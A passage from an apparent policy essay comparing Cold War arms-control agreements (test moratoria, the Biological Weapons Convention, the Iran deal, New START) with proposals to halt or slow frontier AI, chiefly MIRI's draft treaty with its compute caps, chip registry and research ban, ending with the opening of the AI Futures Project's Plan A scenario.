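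The United States had meanwhile dismantled most of its testing infrastructure. It managed an underground test within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests in each year:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
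| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |

Despite the moratorium, the two countries together averaged 61 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with about 80 a year in 1957 and 1958. The moratorium therefore prevented some tests and postponed many others.

### What the moratorium's collapse does and doesn't prove

American officials concluded that they should never again accept a halt in testing without inspection. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a meeting in October 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to join "another moratorium hoax". Time's *The Atom* reported that November that most experts thought the Soviet Union had spent at least a year preparing to resume testing, and that some suspected it of testing underground all along. The later tally lists no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960, so the suspicion of underground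 testing was probably wrong, but the Soviet Union could not have disproved it without inspections.

Burr and Montford find that both governments were under pressure to resume nuclear testing. The Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy to test, and the Soviet military pressed Khrushchev, who resumed first, during a crisis over Berlin. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, treats the moratorium as a success, although it later failed, because it held for nearly three years and across two presidencies. Richard Moore's archival study, *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that Britain was very reluctant to resume and that its military and atomic scientists did not lobby hard for tests, so weapons establishments do not always push hard to end a ban.

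The Soviet Union also gained less from the breakout than the shock suggested. At the October meeting, Scoville reported that none of the 24 Soviet tests so far had shown anything beyond American capabilities. Rusk asked whether the United States would still have the advantage if atmospheric testing stopped that day, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said it would. Paul Nitze, another Pentagon official, feared that the Soviet Union might increase its military capabilities three to five times over those of the United States, but Scoville and the head of the CIA disagreed on technical grounds.

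A government could prepare in the same way during a moratorium on AI. The test moratorium stopped explosions but allowed weapons design to continue, and a ban on large training runs might similarly allow research to continue. Because of the compute overhang, the government would not need a special test site. In 1961 the side that had stayed ready gained a lead of almost eight months in atmospheric testing. That did not matter much, because the United States already had enough weapons to retaliate against any attack. Eight months could matter far more if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

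The start of a breakout from an AI agreement would also be harder to notice. The Soviet Union announced its plans, and a 50-megaton explosion was impossible to hide. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions.

### Why the 1963 treaty lasted

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a permanent ban on nuclear tests, but they still could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev would accept two or three a year, while American negotiators asked for eight to ten and Kennedy would have considered five or six. An informal conversation without an interpreter made matters worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away believing the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, which he denied.

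Scientists from both countries had suggested automatic earthquake recorders, or "black boxes", as a way round the problem. Khrushchev liked the idea, but Kennedy replied that the two or three stations on offer were far too few, and his science adviser warned that they could not replace inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections.

The negotiators then turned to a narrower agreement that the United States had first proposed in 1959. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. Each side could monitor the other from outside its territory, using aircraft, earthquake sensors and other instruments, so neither had to let inspectors in.

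This monitoring was good but imperfect. The State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee, February 27*, from early 1963, counted 44 Soviet tests in the 1961 series, while the modern count is 59. American instruments apparently missed about a quarter of the explosions, presumably mostly small ones. But a useful programme of atmospheric tests would have needed many explosions, and a government was unlikely to hide all of them. It also had little reason to try, since it could legally do most of the same work underground. In the detection formula above, this means a high chance of being caught and a small gain from cheating.

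The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was easy to keep because it restricted so little. The United States conducted 815 of its 1,030 tests underground, and the Soviet Union 496 of its 715. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine. The American military chiefs, who could probably have blocked it in the Senate, accepted it on condition that testing and improvements in monitoring continued. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

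The United States and the Soviet Union both broke the Limited Test Ban Treaty in small ways. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive material, and in 1970 the American Baneberry test sent radioactive particles into Canada. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the two governments quietly agreed not to publicise such leaks. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still outlasted the Soviet Union, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* points out. It survived because leaks brought no military advantage and neither France nor China was close to overtaking the superpowers.

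The obvious way to apply this to AI is to limit activities that rivals can see from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. Such a narrow deal would be easier to negotiate and verify than a ban on research. But it would probably shift effort into whatever remained legal or hidden, much as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground. The superpowers could accept that shift because their main purpose was to end fallout, and moving tests underground largely did so. An AI agreement would aim to delay superintelligence, and better training methods developed out of sight could defeat that aim without any visible breach.

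### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 because he thought nuclear weapons were deterrent enough.

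The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and other medical products, did much of the new work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak, working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. He said that a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. These are one insider's figures, but American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in the 1990s found ten fermentation tanks of 20,000 litres each.

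The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory and said so publicly the next year, but several American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city after the Soviet collapse. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory in the days before they fell ill. It published this result in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

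Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in 1989 and described a network far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private and obtained visits to four sites in January 1991. Their experts saw equipment that was hard to explain as peaceful research, but their hosts denied having a weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders cannot be sure that all the work stopped.

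Suspicion alone did not stop the programme. The same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, so satellite pictures of a factory proved little. Nobody had the right to inspect it, and the Soviet veto blocked the only formal route for a complaint. Even after Pasechnik's defection gave Western leaders good evidence, they kept the dispute quiet because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and on cuts to other weapons.

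The lack of inspectors, the usual explanation for the convention's failure, is probably part of the reason, but the 1991 visits suggest that inspectors would have struggled without an insider to tell them where to look and what to ask. American intelligence had also used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about secret American weapons work, and the historian and former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff thinks this may have encouraged the Soviet programme. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a lie. If their view was typical, inspecting the United States might have done as much good as inspecting the Soviet Union, by removing one of the reasons to cheat. It is hard to know how much weight to give this explanation, since officials who want a weapon can find it convenient to believe that the enemy has one.

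The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest of these precedents to a covert AI project. Biology, like AI, has many civilian uses that resemble the military ones, so a hostile government can hide forbidden work inside an ordinary industry. The Soviet case also shows that tens of thousands of people in a closed society can keep a secret for well over a decade, and a covert AI project might need only hundreds.

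An AI project's machines would be harder to hide than its people, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. A pathogen, by contrast, can grow from a single vial. An undetected violation could also matter more. The Soviet biological programme ran for the convention's first 17 years without changing the balance of power, because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons. That long would give a covert AI project ample time to change the balance, if superintelligence is as powerful as its would-be builders expect.

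Private companies also affected the convention's later history. In the 1990s its members negotiated a system of inspections, which worried American drug and biotechnology companies because inspectors might learn their trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheater but would put commercial secrets and biodefence research at risk. AI companies could make the same argument, and they would have more to lose because most of their value lies in their models and training methods.

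### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

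Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the whole supply chain, from uranium mills to centrifuge workshops. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure had to settle the matter within 24 days. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages, enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

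Verification of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has a good record, except in finding undeclared sites. After the United States withdrew, inspectors found traces of uranium, apparently left over from old work, at places that Iran had never declared. The traces do not show that Iran broke the 2015 limits, but they illustrate that it is easier to watch declared sites closely than to be sure there are no others. This matters for an AI agreement because a covert project would be at an undeclared site.

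Trump objected mainly to the terms, because the most important limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. He could withdraw on his own because President Obama had never submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". An AI agreement that an American president made in the same way would be just as easy to leave.

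Critics of the Iran nuclear deal think any narrow bargain with a government that remains hostile in other ways will end the same way. Its defenders reply that it was working until the United States left. Both can be right, because the deal did what it promised about uranium but did not satisfy people whose main concern was Iran's power in the region.

### New START

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. The treaty therefore allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections before pausing them in 2020 because of the pandemic.

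Russia refused to restart inspections under the New START treaty in 2022, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but American inspectors could no longer check whether it did. The treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments had already used in 2021, and they had not negotiated a replacement.

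Calling New START a failure may be too harsh, since it ran for the full 15 years that its text permitted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites New START and the Iran deal as warnings that a slowdown should not last too long, but it also notes that New START and its predecessor together held for decades. Inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but they did not survive the full-scale war in Ukraine, in which the United States armed Ukraine against Russia.

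Arms controllers often advise governments to keep an agreement separate from their other disputes, and McDonnell recommends this too. The United States and China would find this hard to do because their most dangerous dispute is over Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC. A crisis there would immediately affect the hardware that an AI agreement was meant to control.

The United States and China would also have less time to repair a damaged AI agreement. Russia suspended New START three years before it expired, but missiles and submarines take years to build, so neither arsenal changed enough in that time to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. At the present rate, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would grow sixteenfold in three years, so a suspension of inspections that long could make an AI agreement worthless.

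### Limits of the comparison with arms control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that arms control can work for AI, which they place in a "dead zone." Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so an inspector would have to examine a system closely to tell them apart. But AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination would expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. By contrast, governments could tolerate nuclear inspections because an IAEA inspector in a power plant learned very little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

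Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by requiring special hardware or digital markers. They believe companies would join to gain access to government markets and to avoid exclusion from others. They cite long-range rockets as an example of how a political choice can separate two uses of one technology. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

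Their objection is serious for any treaty on the military uses of AI, but it applies less directly to a slowdown or a moratorium, which would restrict the most capable systems whatever their purpose. Inspectors would not need to separate military from civilian work, only to know how large a training run was, or whether one was taking place at all. Inspections could still expose secrets unrelated to the treaty, because the same data centre might hold company secrets, private data and military software. Khrushchev similarly worried that inspectors looking for bombs might notice how few he had.

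Two of their assumptions are also open to doubt. They think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories, and point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. DeepSeek's success shows that chip controls have limits, but TSMC and ASML remain choke points. They also expect the leading powers to reach each milestone so close together that the first mover could not reshape the international order. If they are right about this, weaker inspections could be enough to deter cheating. Such inspections could also be enough if Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation.

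From three cases in the early Cold War, McDonnell concludes that rivals cooperate best on nuclear risks when neither expects the other to gain more from the deal, when leaders think in decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. The sample is small, and he chose it from a single rivalry. Still, a US–China agreement on AI would have trouble meeting the first condition from the start, because the two sides would be bargaining over the American lead in compute. McDonnell advises making inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that they become a way to gather intelligence.

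An agreement to stop frontier AI would also have to restrain private companies whose investors had funded the restricted activity, which none of these earlier agreements had to do. The American and Soviet governments controlled the nuclear weapons programmes they agreed to limit, and Biopreparat was a state organisation that only pretended to be civilian. When Eisenhower stopped testing, the weapons laboratories could complain, but the government remained their only customer. An American president who agreed to stop frontier AI would be stopping the main business of some of the country's most valuable companies, and they could campaign to end the agreement for as long as it lasted.

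## A draft treaty to halt AI development: the MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at MIRI, is the most detailed plan for a moratorium. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text and explains the reasons and precedents for each. The researchers call their numbers best guesses and accept that no government would sign the treaty today. The draft is still useful because it specifies what a halt would require of governments and of the companies they would have to restrain.

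### Earlier drafts and the Statement on Superintelligence

The idea of capping training compute by treaty is older than the MIRI agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and national regulation of those above 10^21. Governments would report their own hardware and meet at least once a year to review the cap. Once the treaty was in force, they would negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap. The draft does not ban research into better training methods.

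In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the same limits on training as the MIRI agreement but is governed differently. A council of fifteen countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would decide most questions by majority. A request for a medium-sized training run would be approved automatically if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days. MIRI's November draft replaced the fifteen countries with two, gave each a veto, and dropped automatic approval. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then be outvoted, which makes the treaty easier for them to sign, but either could obstruct it alone.

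The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement sets out no treaty terms, such as thresholds or inspections, so its signatories may disagree about almost everything in the MIRI agreement.

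### Two countries in charge

The parties to the MIRI agreement would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. The text defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can safely test for that, the parties would treat anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission as trying to build it. An accuser would have to prove the size of the training run but not the developer's intentions.

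An Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote unless the two founders admitted them to the Council. Scher and colleagues think this arrangement reflects who has power over AI. It also means asking countries such as France and India to give up frontier AI under rules that two other governments control.

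Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the treaty without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

### The limits on training

The treaty's limits depend on how many operations a training run uses:

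| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of code and data, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The technical body could grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A thousand would reach 10^24 in 12 days.

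The middle range gives each government unusual power over the other's companies. An American firm that wanted to train a modest model, at a cost of perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, would need a Chinese inspector's approval. The inspector would know what the firm was training and could refuse or demand changes.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how the limits work. Engineers estimate the FLOP of a run by multiplying three numbers: the parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each token, the number of tokens in the training data, and six. A token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

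6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is more than three times the cap. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap.

DeepSeek-V3 itself would stay legal, because the treaty lets people keep using any model that existed before the treaty took effect. Anyone could also train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the original run. Scher and colleagues set this lower limit for further training because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025 and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those copies, but they might prevent large improvements to them.

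MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but developers learn that only after training it, when it may be too late. The agreement instead caps training at 10^24 FLOP, because developers can calculate FLOP in advance. Nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would need, and MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 is too few. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake hard.

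Some readers of the draft think it is too strict, since a 16-chip cluster would need at least a thousand years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, none of which caused a catastrophe. Others worry that it is too lenient. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, one H100 could do it in little more than a day, and no inspectors could stop it. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found experts divided over what role training compute should play in regulation.

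### Gathering and registering the chips

To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. The treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Each country would have 120 days to register all such clusters and put them in declared sites open to inspection, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they were, but small clusters might move to shared sites that their owners used remotely.

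Scher and colleagues' timetable for monitoring is slower than the one in their treaty text. They expect governments to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest could take two years. A cluster of nearly 100 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, so its owner could finish a banned run before anyone found the cluster.

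Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track every chip they produced. The Council could limit annual production to stop a country from building up enough chips for a quick breakout. Parties could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were being used for, which is harder than counting them.

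### The ban on research

Developers can use better methods to get round a cap on compute, so the treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, improving how AI chips are made, and designing faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would divide this research into work that could continue under monitoring and work that would be banned. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned work.

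The treaty would still let companies sell access to existing chatbots and let researchers develop AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they make an exception here because steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, and because one discovery can bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of seven. A new approach to AI might also need few specialised chips, in which case limits on chips would do little.

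### How better methods loosen a fixed cap

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken 10^24 × g^t FLOP at the start. To keep the same ability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the cap to 10^24 / g^t FLOP.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. A month after they published the treaty, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated from newer models that the factor had been between 16 and 60. It predicted a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200. The table shows what different factors would mean if research continued as before.

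| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a run at the cap is worth after two years, in starting FLOP | Years until it matches the largest runs of 2025 | Years until the cap would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 10^26 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20× | 4 × 10^26 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The last column matters most for enforcement, because 16 H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in a week. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall along with the cap. Even at a factor of 3 a year, a single chip would be equivalent to today's 16 in two and a half years.

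The true rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3× to 4×. Some of the lower figures leave out the later stages of training, where companies have recently made large gains but publish little data. All the estimates also depend on benchmarks, and developers can tune a model to score well on them without making it much more useful.

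If MIRI's middle prediction was right, the draft's cap is already much looser than it was. A run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 would achieve what took 2 × 10^25 when the treaty was published, so the cap would have to fall to 5 × 10^22 to be as strict as it was then. MIRI set the cap low partly to allow for such progress, since it expected any treaty to take effect only after one or two years and already suspected that the true factor was well above 3.

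The treaty would probably slow progress even without its research ban. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent gain came from better data, some of it written by other AI models, and from methods that help more as training runs grow. In one experiment, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A treaty that stopped training runs from growing would remove some of these gains, but existing models trained far above the cap could still write training data for new models below it.

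The agreement has several ways to adapt as training methods improve. The technical body would test new models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of compute can achieve, and would propose lower limits when necessary. In an emergency, its head could lower them immediately for 30 days, or longer if both governments agreed. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list, so a new technique would be evidence that someone had done banned research. These measures would do little about runs small enough to escape monitoring, so the treaty depends heavily on the research ban.

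Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that rapid growth in this use of compute could derail regulation based on training-compute thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the idea in a project for MIRI's fellowship programme. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many, to match the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. But the gains from extra tokens shrank and eventually stopped, so the training limit still had some effect.

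Ruiloba Portilla was less reassuring about a second possibility, in which a model spends a long time producing excellent answers and developers train a new model on them. The cost of running one standard set of tests fell about 73-fold a year, so such answers are becoming cheap to produce. Public data doesn't show whether companies can repeat the cycle to produce ever better models of the same size.

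### States that refuse to join, and states that leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country would take perhaps two years to catch up. The treaty therefore has to restrain countries that never sign it. Members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to these countries, and could add sanctions. To encourage countries to join, the treaty would let members own chips and use them under supervision. It also permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence.

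A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approved or destroy them. To leave, the United States would thus have to surrender or destroy much of its AI industry with China's agreement, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would give a government even less reason to announce that it was leaving, and inspectors could not force a nuclear power to give up its data centres.

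Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could seize them. They left these out of the draft to keep its demands to a minimum.

### How the halt would begin and end

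Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. They describe a possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems each year, and notify each other before large training runs.
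3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. They bring the treaty into force.
5. Governments put resources into making superintelligence safe and preparing society for it.
6. They build it, under joint safety arrangements.

The early stages could be worth having even if the later ones never followed, but they do not slow AI down. Scher and colleagues argue in the same paper that governments must halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system. The first three stages would therefore have to be very quick for the halt to come in time. AI changes too fast for the decade of confidence-building that would suit a slower-changing weapon.

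The draft treaty has unlimited duration and sets no conditions for lifting the halt, though its Council can amend it. In the paper's discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers had been solving problems in alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want) for years and had agreed on methods for aligning a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

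### The assumptions and costs they accept

Scher and colleagues propose a plan this strict because they think that alignment is probably very hard, that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that defences against some AI-made weapons would come too late. They also doubt that a short pause would be enough. Its supporters hope to have AI systems do most of the alignment research, but Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might be untrustworthy or too weak to solve the problem. Someone who rejects one of these beliefs might accept the chip register and inspections but want a higher cap or an earlier end.

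MIRI concedes that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, accepting some risk of authoritarian rule, and imposing losses on companies and financial markets. The United States would keep its existing models and its larger stock of chips, but could not use them to train stronger models. MIRI generally answers that racing is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. Many experts take a risk of that size seriously, though perhaps not most. In the 2023 survey MIRI cites, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

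To protect secrets, the draft MIRI agreement proposes supervised access to data, bans on removing files, and lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites. Governments would more easily accept lighter inspection of military data centres, but those are also the places where they would be most likely to hide a project.

Scher and colleagues respond to concerns about authoritarianism by comparing the treaty's dangers with those of having no treaty. The treaty would let governments track researchers and concentrate chips in a few places, but without it, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Transparency and narrow legal powers could limit the treaty's dangers, but there might be no way to limit the power of such a small group. This argument is reasonable if developers can control what they build. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers can't, in which case the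 race would end in catastrophe rather than dictatorship. Their reply will therefore persuade people who worry about powerful companies more than people who trust the companies and think alignment is easy.

### Objections to policing research, a long halt and the power to resume

The research ban would be hard to define as well as to enforce. A better method for training a medical model may also work for a general one, and this may not be clear until someone tries it. In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching mathematical ideas would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone thought of it. But the courts never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the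 hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

MIRI's researchers hope the small number of experts makes the ban practical. They count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Most researchers obey the law and want paid work, so ending the funding and prestige of this research would probably reduce it sharply. However, millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new method might need only a handful of them and ordinary computers.

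Advances in AI have since weakened the case. Scher and colleagues assumed in August 2025 that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so governments could let them run and focus on stopping new training. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. If the halt began now, banned research could continue in data centres legally running old models. Scher and colleagues foresaw that more capable models would require monitoring how people use AI as well as how they train it, which they said would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

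A halt lasting decades would also limit safety researchers to old models, and it would give chips more time to accumulate and rivals more time to hide a project. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between risking a rival's secret superintelligence and abandoning the treaty to build their own. They also say that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially. They favour a treaty that can last longer because governments could end it early, whereas extending a short one would require a new agreement. That is sensible if alignment is as hard as they think, but leaders would have to accept open-ended sacrifices before anyone knows how much time is needed.

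Washington and Beijing would decide whether to resume development. Either could keep the halt in place forever by refusing to amend the treaty, and together they could end it whatever scientists thought. Other countries would share the risk but have no vote. Miotti's draft would let an international agency lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" of safety, and the Statement on Superintelligence would require both scientific consensus and public support. Neither specifies how to measure these conditions. Under the MIRI agreement, the government that expected to win a renewed race would have a reason to accept the evidence of safety first, while its rival would have a reason to keep asking for more.

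## A draft deal to slow AI development: Plan A

The MIRI agreement has no end date, but the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* works towards one. It is a year-by-year story by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) explains that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race would end in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power.

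The authors recommend the deal but don't expect it to happen, and the story describes what they think would follow if it did. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped with Plan A, says, speaking for himself, that the story assumes the US government makes only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The authors chose to write a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

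In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo summarized the plan in four principles: buy time, publish all frontier research, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible in case the deal fails.

### The timetable and the chips

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race |
| January 2030 | They resume building more capable systems, under inspection |
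| 2030 to 2033 | The world's compute grows about fivefold a year |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at AI that matches the best human experts |
| 2036 to 2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
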